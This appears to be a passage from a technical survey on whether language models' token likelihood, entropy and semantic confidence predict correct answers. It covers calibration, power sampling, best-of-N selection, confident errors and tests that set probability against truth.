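Semantic entropy can also differ from token entropy for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper attributes the difference to uncertainty about the answer that token probabilities don't capture. But a token entropy that low means the model gave "D" a probability above 0.999, and it would then almost never produce three other letters in five draws, so the two measurements probably used different settings.

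The grouping step adds its own errors. Kuhn and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 92.7 percent of pairs for trivia and 95.5 percent for questions about a passage. If ten samples all mean the same thing but the judge puts three of them in a separate group, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats instead of zero. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the judge separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so a correct answer about the launch of a television service looked like a confabulation.

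Judges may also confuse close meanings more often than distant ones. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) and *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) show that such differences change how quickly the best possible estimate improves with more samples.

### Calibration over meanings

Semantic entropy can rank answers, but an overseer can't tell from an entropy of 0.33 nats how likely an answer is to be right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, note that earlier work on uncertainty about meaning mostly measured discrimination and neglected calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration and found that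 base models are often well calibrated over meanings, although developers train them only to predict tokens.

Their definition starts from a collapsing function B, which assigns every answer to one of a finite number of classes. For the question about France, B would send "Paris" and "It's Paris" to the same class. The semantic confidence is the total likelihood of the most likely class, 0.60 in the invented example. The semantic accuracy is 1 if that class matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model is semantically calibrated if, at every level of semantic confidence, its average semantic accuracy equals that confidence. The theory allows any B, and a model can be calibrated for one grouping but not for another.

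Cross-entropy training never mentions meanings, so calibration over them needs an explanation. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70 percent on a set of questions, but only 60 percent of the reference texts fall in its top class. One could multiply the likelihood of every text in the top class by 0.6/0.7 and that of every other text by 0.4/0.3. The probabilities would still sum to one, and the average loss would change by

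−0.6 log(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) = −0.023 nats per question.

The adjustment is the same for every wording of an answer, so the gain doesn't depend on which wording the reference text uses. A miscalibrated model could therefore easily reach a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for B if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its semantic confidence, lowers its loss.

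The proof alone doesn't show that real models are calibrated. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that training a base model uses up every loss reduction that is easy for the model to learn. They consider this plausible and offer partial theoretical support. The assumption is probably safest for large calibration errors, because the possible reduction in loss shrinks with the square of the error. Closing a gap of 1 percentage point would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, roughly a hundredth of the reduction from closing a 10-point gap.

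The argument also ties a model's confidence to its training text, which may repeat myths, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On ordinary trivia, where most writers agree with the answer key, calibration to text and calibration to truth are nearly the same. This also limits the disagreement with Wagner and Abend, who warn against reading a model's probability for an answer as its confidence in that answer.

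### Predicting the answer before writing it

A model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the likelihood of whole texts directly. To lower its semantic confidence from 70 to 60 percent, it has to change the probability of each token according to where that token is likely to lead. Let g be the chance that an answer starting with a given token ends up in the top class. The probability of the token must then change by a factor of g × 0.6/0.7 + (1 − g) × 0.4/0.3. If the top class is Paris, the first tokens might change as follows:

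| First token | Chance g of a Paris answer | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1.0 | × 0.86 |
| "It" | 0.7 | × 1.00 |
| "Lyon" | 0.0 | × 1.33 |

After "It's", the model has to repeat the adjustment for the names that could follow. It therefore needs some internal estimate of g. It also needs an estimate of its semantic confidence before it writes anything, since that determines whether an adjustment is needed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment if these estimates were available.

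From this they derive that a base model should be semantically calibrated when it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. It doesn't have to predict which class is right. This should be feasible when the question asks for the capital of France, however the model words its answer. It should be hard when the model reasons step by step to solve a problem, because it usually can't tell which number it will reach until it has done the work.

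They tested the condition by adding a small set of trainable weights (LoRA) to base models. They trained these weights to give final answers directly from the question, each as often as it appeared in 50 of the model's own samples. The test covered five Qwen2.5 models and three response styles on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Models whose answer distribution was easy to learn this way were also well calibrated. Calibration was poor with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Since the test needs no reference answers, an overseer could use it to judge whether a base model's semantic confidence is likely to be reliable on new questions.

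### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

In their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model for a short answer, a full sentence or, on mathematics, a chain of thought. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and every prompt included five solved examples. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by final answer, using another language model where simple text processing wasn't enough.

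Across more than 650 evaluations, only base models that answered briefly or in a sentence were reliably calibrated. The pattern is clear in the calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct, a collection of mostly competition-level problems. The measure is a smoothed version of expected calibration error:

| Model and response style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
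|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

Errors around 0.95 are possible only if the model is almost certain of its answers and nearly all of them are wrong. Difficulty with the requested format could explain part of that, so these errors should be interpreted with some caution. The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models doesn't depend on this row, since the tuned models' errors are also about 0.5 when they answer in sentences.

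When base models answered without reasoning, their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over many answers and is seldom confident.

Earlier evidence that post-training damages calibration, such as the decline in GPT-4's calibration, came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and wording plays no part. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) for this evidence. Their own results extend the finding to free-form answers, where the post-trained models were typically overconfident.

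Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage to find out which kind of post-training causes miscalibration. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second had also been trained to imitate example responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as base training. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the responses that people or other models prefer. The third was badly miscalibrated, and the first two were better. This fits the theory, because only cross-entropy training rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy. But the comparison covers a single lineage, and the stated conclusion has since become broader. In the 2025 version, they attribute the miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning" (RL is reinforcement learning), whereas in the ICLR 2026 abstract they say that "instruction-tuning procedures"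 break calibration.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often accounted for only a modest share of them. If 60 percent of the solutions reach the right number and the rest reach various wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 0.60 even though the top answer is right. An overseer who took that figure literally would reject many good answers. (The same pattern makes majority voting attractive as a training reward.) With chain of thought, instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the harder ones.

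Estimating semantic confidence requires many samples and a way to group them by meaning. For a base model that gives short answers in a fixed format, the likelihood of a single answer may be a good substitute, because one wording then has nearly all of the answer's probability. For a full sentence, the likelihood is only a lower bound on the answer's probability and can be far below it.

### Errors that every sample repeats

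If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the samples fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a consistent right answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods a model produces because training rewarded them.

Taking more samples doesn't show whether a claim is true. A model that gives a myth a probability of 0.98 will repeat it in all of ten samples 82 percent of the time, and taking a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.98.

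*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with five samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The wrong answers were slightly less consistent on average, but most were too consistent to distinguish from right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task.

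Token probabilities seem unlikely to work well for catching a consistently wrong model, though *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests they could in principle if the model gives its own output a low probability. If every sample has the same meaning, that meaning probably has nearly all of the probability, so a low likelihood for one text mostly shows that the model could have worded it differently.

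A model with perfect semantic calibration still gets some confident answers wrong. If its semantic confidence is 95 percent on each of 1,000 questions, it gets about 50 wrong, and the confidence can't be used to identify them because it is the same for every question. Calibration does make the number of errors predictable, whereas the number can't be reliably predicted from the confidence of an overconfident post-trained model.

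Srey and colleagues prove a limit on how well any score can separate right answers from wrong ones. If the score and correctness have I nats of mutual information, and a fraction p of the answers is right, the AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most √(I / (2p(1 − p))). With half the answers right and 0.005 nats of mutual information, the AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They also construct a case in which a right and a wrong answer differ at one decisive word and the model continues equally smoothly after either, so ordinary entropy has almost no information about correctness.

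Recalibrating the score with around 32 labeled answers was enough to improve calibration considerably. But recalibration can't separate answers that have the same score, so when every sample repeats the same error, an overseer needs evidence other than the samples' agreement.

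## How well likelihood predicts correct answers across questions and within one

An overseer can use likelihood to decide which of a model's answers to trust across many questions, or to choose among several answers to one question. It works much better for comparing answers across questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one five times each, with these invented log-probabilities:

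| Answer | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | −10, right | −30, wrong |
| Second | −11, right | −31, wrong |
| Third | −12, wrong | −32, right |
| Fourth | −13, right | −33, wrong |
| Least likely | −14, right | −34, wrong |

The right answer is likelier in 20 of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC over all ten answers is 0.80. But 16 of those 20 pairs match a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. Within each question, the AUROC is 0.5. An overseer who accepts only answers with a log-likelihood above −20 gets four right answers out of five, but one who takes the likeliest answer to the hard question gets a wrong answer.

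### Comparing answers to different questions

Zenn and Geiping looked for a relationship between log-probability and correctness using eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Their paper gives the number of models as both 12 and 14, but the models it lists come to 14: base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 in four sizes, of two Qwen2.5 models and of Olmo 3 7B. They made four kinds of comparison:

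| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | Model, benchmark, method and setting |
| Within a question | The sampled answer | Question, model, method and setting |
| Within a method | A setting, such as the number of candidates | Model, benchmark and method |
| Across methods | The decoding method | Model and benchmark |

An overseer can learn how to judge existing answers from comparisons within a dataset or a question. Comparisons of settings and methods show whether a model's outputs become more correct when a developer makes them more likely.

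Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers within a dataset by log-probability into ten equal bins, then correlated the bins' average log-probability with their accuracy. The correlation was usually positive. It was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it was nearly perfect for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. For the same model, it was weaker but still positive on graduate-level science (GPQA), medicine (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The decoding method made little difference.

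These correlations overstate how strongly likelihood is related to correctness for single answers, because averaging within bins removes most of the noise. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 45 percent in the lowest bin to 55 percent in the highest, and the bins were evenly spaced in log-probability, the correlation would be 1 but the AUROC would be only about 0.54. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations on the individual answers, which showed the same pattern across benchmarks but were less extreme.

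On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum number of words, the correlation was negative for base models and slightly positive for post-trained ones. Response length doesn't seem to explain the negative result. Short responses have higher log-probabilities and are more likely to miss a minimum length, but using the mean log-probability instead hardly changed the rank correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models had seen too little instruction-following data, or that they couldn't distinguish likely responses that follow the formatting rules from likely responses that break them.

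The correlation between log-probability and correctness was also higher where models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and method, the strength of this correlation itself correlated with accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. This makes sense for multiple-choice questions, because a model that is guessing has no reason to assign higher probability to its correct guesses than to its wrong ones. However, the results cluster by benchmark, so part of the trend may reflect other differences between benchmarks such as MATH500 and IFEval.

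Post-trained models had more consistently positive correlations than base models. This surprised Zenn and Geiping because researchers usually find base models better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because base models' good calibration over meanings concerns the total probability of an answer across all its wordings, while this test ranks single texts.

### Comparing answers to the same question

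To compare answers to the same question, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers per question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. The correlations were centered on zero on five of the six benchmarks, and the average was positive only on MATH500. The correlation tended to be higher for questions the model usually got right, but it varied widely.

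Many questions had negative correlations, but this doesn't show that likelihood is misleading for them. Even if likelihood and correctness were unrelated, correlations computed from 32 answers would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The low sampling temperature may also hide some of the relationship, since it removes most of the unlikely answers.

A simple calculation shows why likelihood is such a weak signal of correctness within a question. Suppose a right and a wrong solution differ at one decisive step, where the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.1. That step raises the right solution's log-likelihood by 1.9 nats relative to the wrong one's. If the log probabilities of the other tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, wording alone gives the total for a 500-token solution a standard deviation of about 22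 nats. With normally distributed totals, the right solution would be likelier in only 52 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for five-token answers. Likelihood carries additional information across questions, because a model tends to be less certain throughout an answer to a difficult question.

Zenn and Geiping tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on answers of at most 3,072 tokens, and they switched off extended reasoning in the main tests. When they switched it on, the Qwen3 models often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) partly address these limits in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, where they test five reasoning models of up to about 32 billion parameters on two years of the AIME mathematics contest and on GPQA.

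They scored each response by averaging a measure of certainty over its tokens. One measure was the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, which is close to the mean log-probability but does not depend on which token the model sampled. Another was the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth. To compare questions, they calculated how often the one of two questions with the higher accuracy also had the higher average score. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

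| Measure | Within a question (AUROC) | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token's log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The contrast that Zenn and Geiping found also appears in models that reason at length, though it varied by model. Within a question, the log-probability measure scored 0.667 for the smaller Gemma 4 model and 0.471, slightly worse than chance, for the larger one.

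Part of the advantage across questions comes from questions a model always or never gets right. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the logit gap's score across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the difference between that score and the score within questions was no longer statistically clear. The difference remained for the log-probability measure.

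Their data also show that an overall AUROC can easily hide the problem. On average, 99 percent of the pairs of right and wrong responses in a benchmark came from different questions. The logit gap was higher for the right response in 80.1 percent of these pairs, but in only 58.3 percent of pairs from the same question. Pooling all the pairs gave an AUROC of 0.799. An overseer who reads "AUROC 0.8" in a paper therefore can't assume that the score works well for choosing between two answers to the same question.

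The first 1,000 tokens of a response were about as useful as the whole response for ranking questions, but they were little use for telling which response to a question was right. That information was concentrated near the end, and the AUROC within a question was only 0.633 even when Zhou and colleagues scored just the tokens of the final answer. Averages over a whole response also depend on the kind of text it contains. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words, and later pieces of a word get higher certainty than its first piece. A response with more formulas can therefore look more certain for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

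### Power sampling

A weak signal within questions limits what a decoding method can gain by favoring likely answers. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) proposed for reasoning problems in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draws whole answers with probability

p_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α,

where α is greater than 1 and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. This shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, which researchers call sharpening. At α = 1 it is ordinary sampling, and as α grows it approaches always producing the mode.

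A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, so it doesn't account for where a token leads. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. (This adapts an example from Karan and Du, whose probabilities add up to only 0.9.) With α = 2, power sampling weights the first opening by 0.4² = 0.16 and the second by 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it chooses the first 57 percent of the time. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.5 weights them by 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it chooses the first only 31 percent of the time.

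Nobody can add up P^α over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate power sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with an acceptance probability that depends on how likely the model finds each version and how likely the rewriting step was to produce it. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With α = 4, these were the accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

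| Benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning without any training or answer key. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. The extra gain from power sampling varied. For example, it was 15 points for a Phi-3.5 model on HumanEval and 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198, for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA.

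Sharpening works when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all of them combined. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes this situation. In the earlier arithmetic problem, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of twelve wrong answers with probability 0.05. Plain sampling is right 40 percent of the time, and power sampling with α = 4 is right 99.7 percent of the time. If one wrong answer instead has probability 0.45, power sampling with α = 4 is right only 38 percent of the time, and its accuracy falls toward zero as α grows.

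Zenn and Geiping give a formula that covers both cases. If A(α) is the chance that power sampling answers a given question correctly, then

dA/dα = Cov(correctness, log P(y | x)),

where the covariance is over answers to that question drawn from p_α. Raising α therefore helps only while the likelier answers to the same question are more often right. This is the relationship that Zenn and Geiping found to be positive on average only on MATH500, so large gains there give little reason to expect gains elsewhere. A positive correlation across questions doesn't help, because a decoding method can't swap a hard question for an easy one.

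### Picking the likeliest of several answers

The formula describes ideal power sampling, but Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical methods don't achieve it with realistic amounts of computing. As α rises, Karan and Du's method increasingly accepts rewrites simply because they are more likely. A faster method, Power-SMC, develops many texts in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the highest weights. In a run with 64 texts, about eight of them held most of the weight within 64 tokens, and the finished texts had only six distinct beginnings. The likelihood of the output hardly depended on α.

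Talwar and colleagues therefore compared Power-SMC with best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the likeliest. They used N = 16 and a temperature of 0.25. These are accuracies on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25, one answer | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-16 by log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-16 by mean log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
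| Best-of-16 with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |

Picking likely partial texts every 64 tokens gave almost all of Power-SMC's improvement. For the base model, choosing the finished answer with the highest total log-probability gave no improvement, while choosing by mean log-probability added 4 points. Total log-probability favors short answers, which helps when comparing answers to different mathematics problems but seems to help little when choosing among answers to the same problem.

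On GPQA, the same methods differed little from a single answer at low temperature. Power-SMC changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.7 points, and best-of-16 by −0.8 to +1.4. Selecting every 64 tokens lowered accuracy for all three models.

Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to match the power distribution more closely. The Qwen instruct model reached 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 percent on GPQA, the best results in the comparison. The Phi model did worse on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC, and the Qwen base model began giving answers that were too short. Exact searches for the mode revealed the same preference for short texts. Existing power samplers seem to avoid it only because they don't reach their target distribution.

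Zenn and Geiping's comparisons of methods lead to a similar conclusion over a wider range of tasks. They used sampling at a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline, and no other method reliably beat it, even when given its best setting for each benchmark. Power sampling usually found likelier answers but wasn't always more accurate, while methods that only discard unlikely tokens often produced less likely answers that were correct more often. Beam search usually did worse, but the implementation normalizes for length, so it doesn't search for the likeliest text.

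Changing a method's settings didn't reliably help either. Moving from one extreme setting to the other almost always changed how likely the answers were, but when likelihood rose, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. A developer who wants better answers therefore has to tune settings on questions with known answers rather than rely on likelihood.

According to the abstract on the ICML 2026 page for Zenn and Geiping, power sampling often gives answers that are both likelier and more correct than the baseline's, while beam search and best-of-N often give likelier but less correct ones. In the full paper, power sampling does improve both likelihood and correctness in many cases. But a direct comparison with best-of-N found no consistent difference in accuracy, so the evidence for a general advantage is weak.

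### Weighting votes by probability

Self-consistency samples several solutions to a question and returns the most common final answer. Giving likelier solutions more weight in this vote should help if they are more often right. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally, which they attribute to the lack of a consistent relationship between likelihood and correctness within questions.

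Weighting each vote by its solution's likelihood can also fail because the weights can differ enormously. Suppose nine solutions with a log-probability of −60 agree on the right number, and one with −50 gives a wrong number. The wrong solution has about 22,000 times the weight of each right one, so it wins, and the vote in effect becomes best-of-N. With long solutions, differences of 10 nats can come from wording alone.

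Less extreme weights can improve accuracy slightly. Zhou and colleagues ranked each question's responses by the logit gap over their last 500 tokens and used the rank as the weight, so the top-ranked of ten responses gets 10 votes and the lowest gets 1. With 256 responses per question, this raised average accuracy from 78.7 percent to 79.7 percent, and four of the five models improved. The gain is small partly because weighting can't make the right answer win when too few responses give it. If four of five responses give the same wrong answer, a right one with twice their weight still loses by 4 to 2.

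Likelihood-based scores did more to reduce computation. Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses to each question, stopping once 32 of them had a high logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens. Easy questions reached 32 quickly. With the weighted vote, this method had 79.5 percent accuracy while generating 17.6 percent as many tokens. It relies on the stronger signal, the difference between easy and hard questions.

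In Zenn and Geiping's tests, voting over answers from power sampling improved on ordinary voting for most Qwen3 models on MATH500, but mostly lowered accuracy on GPQA and MMLU. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that a sharpened distribution has to suit the way an overseer combines the samples. Suppose sharpening raises the right answer's share from 60 to 99 percent on one question and lowers it from 55 to 45 percent on another, where a single wrong answer takes the rest. The average share rises from 57.5 to 72 percent, but with many samples, sharpening reduces the number of questions a vote gets right from two to one.

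The right answer's share can fall this way when that answer has several wordings. In the earlier example about the capital of France, raising the probability of each listed wording to the fourth power gives "Lyon" about 58 percent of the total, although the model originally gave Paris 60 percent.

### Confident errors

Likelihood works best across questions, but even there it misses many errors. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) asked 700 short factual questions of six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Mean log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. They then trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the kinds of question on which its log-probability had been low. The trained models made about as few errors as models trained with correctness labels to abstain.

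For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrong answers fell from 44.5 to 16.4 percent of the answers it gave, but it answered only 38 percent of the questions. Right answers therefore fell from about 55 to 32 percent of all questions.

Asaria and colleagues also report that 36 percent of all items were wrong answers with confidence too high for their method to flag. That figure seems to come from a much looser threshold, because in the main comparison only 2 to 7 percent of all questions received a wrong answer. So the number of confident errors depends heavily on the overseer's threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more right answers.

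The scores of right and wrong answers can also be very close. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many of them about obscure facts or events after its training data ended. The mean log-probability was about −0.10 for correct responses and −0.15 for incorrect ones, equivalent to per-token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, and the two ranges mostly overlapped. The five most confident wrong answers had a per-token probability of about 0.95, higher than the average for correct ones. Kazei calls the score weakly informative and not usable as a predictor.

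Asaria and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.755 for the same model, so the signal isn't always this poor. They asked for short answers, whereas Kazei let the model write up to 64 tokens, which gives the wording more influence on the average. In Kazei's test, the model also refused to answer 19 percent of the questions, and its refusals had high probabilities.

A refusal is typical text for a post-trained model, so it should have high likelihood. That likelihood shows that the model was sure to refuse, but not whether it knew the answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make the same point about token entropy, which is as low for learned refusals as for confident correct answers. They expect entropy to become less useful for detecting dishonesty as training makes models more willing to say that they don't know. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by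 identifying refusals from their text and removing them before ranking the remaining answers.

Mason and Anand tested entropy on four instruction-tuned models with 200 questions, half with known answers and half meant to invite fabrication by asking about things such as made-up people and diseases. Token entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for response length. The models' own statements of confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to report more confidence when fabricating. This casts doubt on Wagner and Abend's proposal to rely on stated probabilities, though the test deliberately included many plausible fabrications.

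The entropy signal was reversed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand explain that a model can easily produce a plausible author and year in a familiar format, while recalling the details of a real publication involves more uncertainty. A calibrated model would give each invented citation a low probability, as with the invented birthdays. But the models in this test were all post-trained, and much of a citation is predictable formatting anyway.

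Looking up a cited source shows whether it exists without relying on entropy. When an overseer could check 30 percent of the outputs, choosing them by entropy raised overall accuracy from 75.8 to 90.2 percent. Adding a citation lookup raised it to 91.8 percent.

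## Experiments that set probability against the right answer

The correct answer to a question is usually also typical text, so researchers can't tell from a correlation between likelihood and correctness whether likelihood tracks truth or only typical text. They can separate the two by setting tasks whose correct answer is unusual text, or by changing a well-known question so that its usual answer becomes wrong.

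### Decoding odd sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used tasks with exactly one right answer. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so the content shouldn't matter. They took 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers. To get very unlikely answers, they replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length and shuffled the result. The encoded messages were about equally probable in each set, so only the answers differed in probability.

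These are accuracies for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues also changed single words in the news sentences. One message, about people building a bridge, contained the phrase "of their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "of their own". For sentences like this, GPT-4 produced the ordinary version more often than the correct, altered one, an error they call regularizing. They ran the model at a temperature of zero, so it must have given the wrong word a higher probability than the right one where the two versions diverged. An overseer who ranked the two versions by the model's likelihood would probably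 have picked the wrong one.

Bayes' rule explains why this happens:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, P(message | answer) would be zero for every wrong answer, and how ordinary an answer was wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the encoded letters favor "owl" over "own" by only 99 to 1, while ordinary English favors "own" by 10,000 to 1. The product then favors "own" by about 100 to 1. The less well a model has learned a task, the more its answers should resemble familiar text. With rot-10, a much rarer cipher, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

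Reasoning models do much better on these tests, but they still do worse when the right answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92 percent for the likeliest answers and 47 percent for the least likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Accuracy alone can hide the effect of probability, because extra reasoning can make up for it. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from both the first and second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

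### Familiar problems with a changed answer

Tests of newer models often alter a problem that is common online. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) rewrote 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

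| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a trick. To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less often it solved the altered version (0.76). This is good evidence that familiarity causes the errors, because familiarity with the same riddles helped the models on the originals and hurt them on the altered versions.

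Extended reasoning doesn't always prevent such errors. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, two strong reasoning models of early 2025, often fell by more than 60 percent when the conditions of elementary-school problems changed slightly. Models show a similar weakness on probability puzzles. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that models averaged 0.96 accuracy on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Accuracy dropped by over 20 percent when they disguised well-known puzzles, which suggests the models had partly been recalling the answers.

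One objection is that a model may treat a small change as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. McCoy and colleagues accept that users sometimes want this, and "owl" for "own" does look like a slip. The objection is weaker for the riddles, since most people took the altered versions literally. Even where it holds, an overseer still has a problem, because a model that silently corrects the question will give a high probability to an answer that is wrong for the question as written.

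### Falsehoods that people repeat

In the cipher tests, the wrong answers were likely only because they read like normal English. A false answer can also be likely because many people believe it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood on the model's training text. An example is the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. By the cross-entropy argument, a model that learns its training text better should give this claim a higher probability. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 is a different kind of error, because no body of text makes that number a likely answer, and a model that learned its training text better would make fewer such mistakes.

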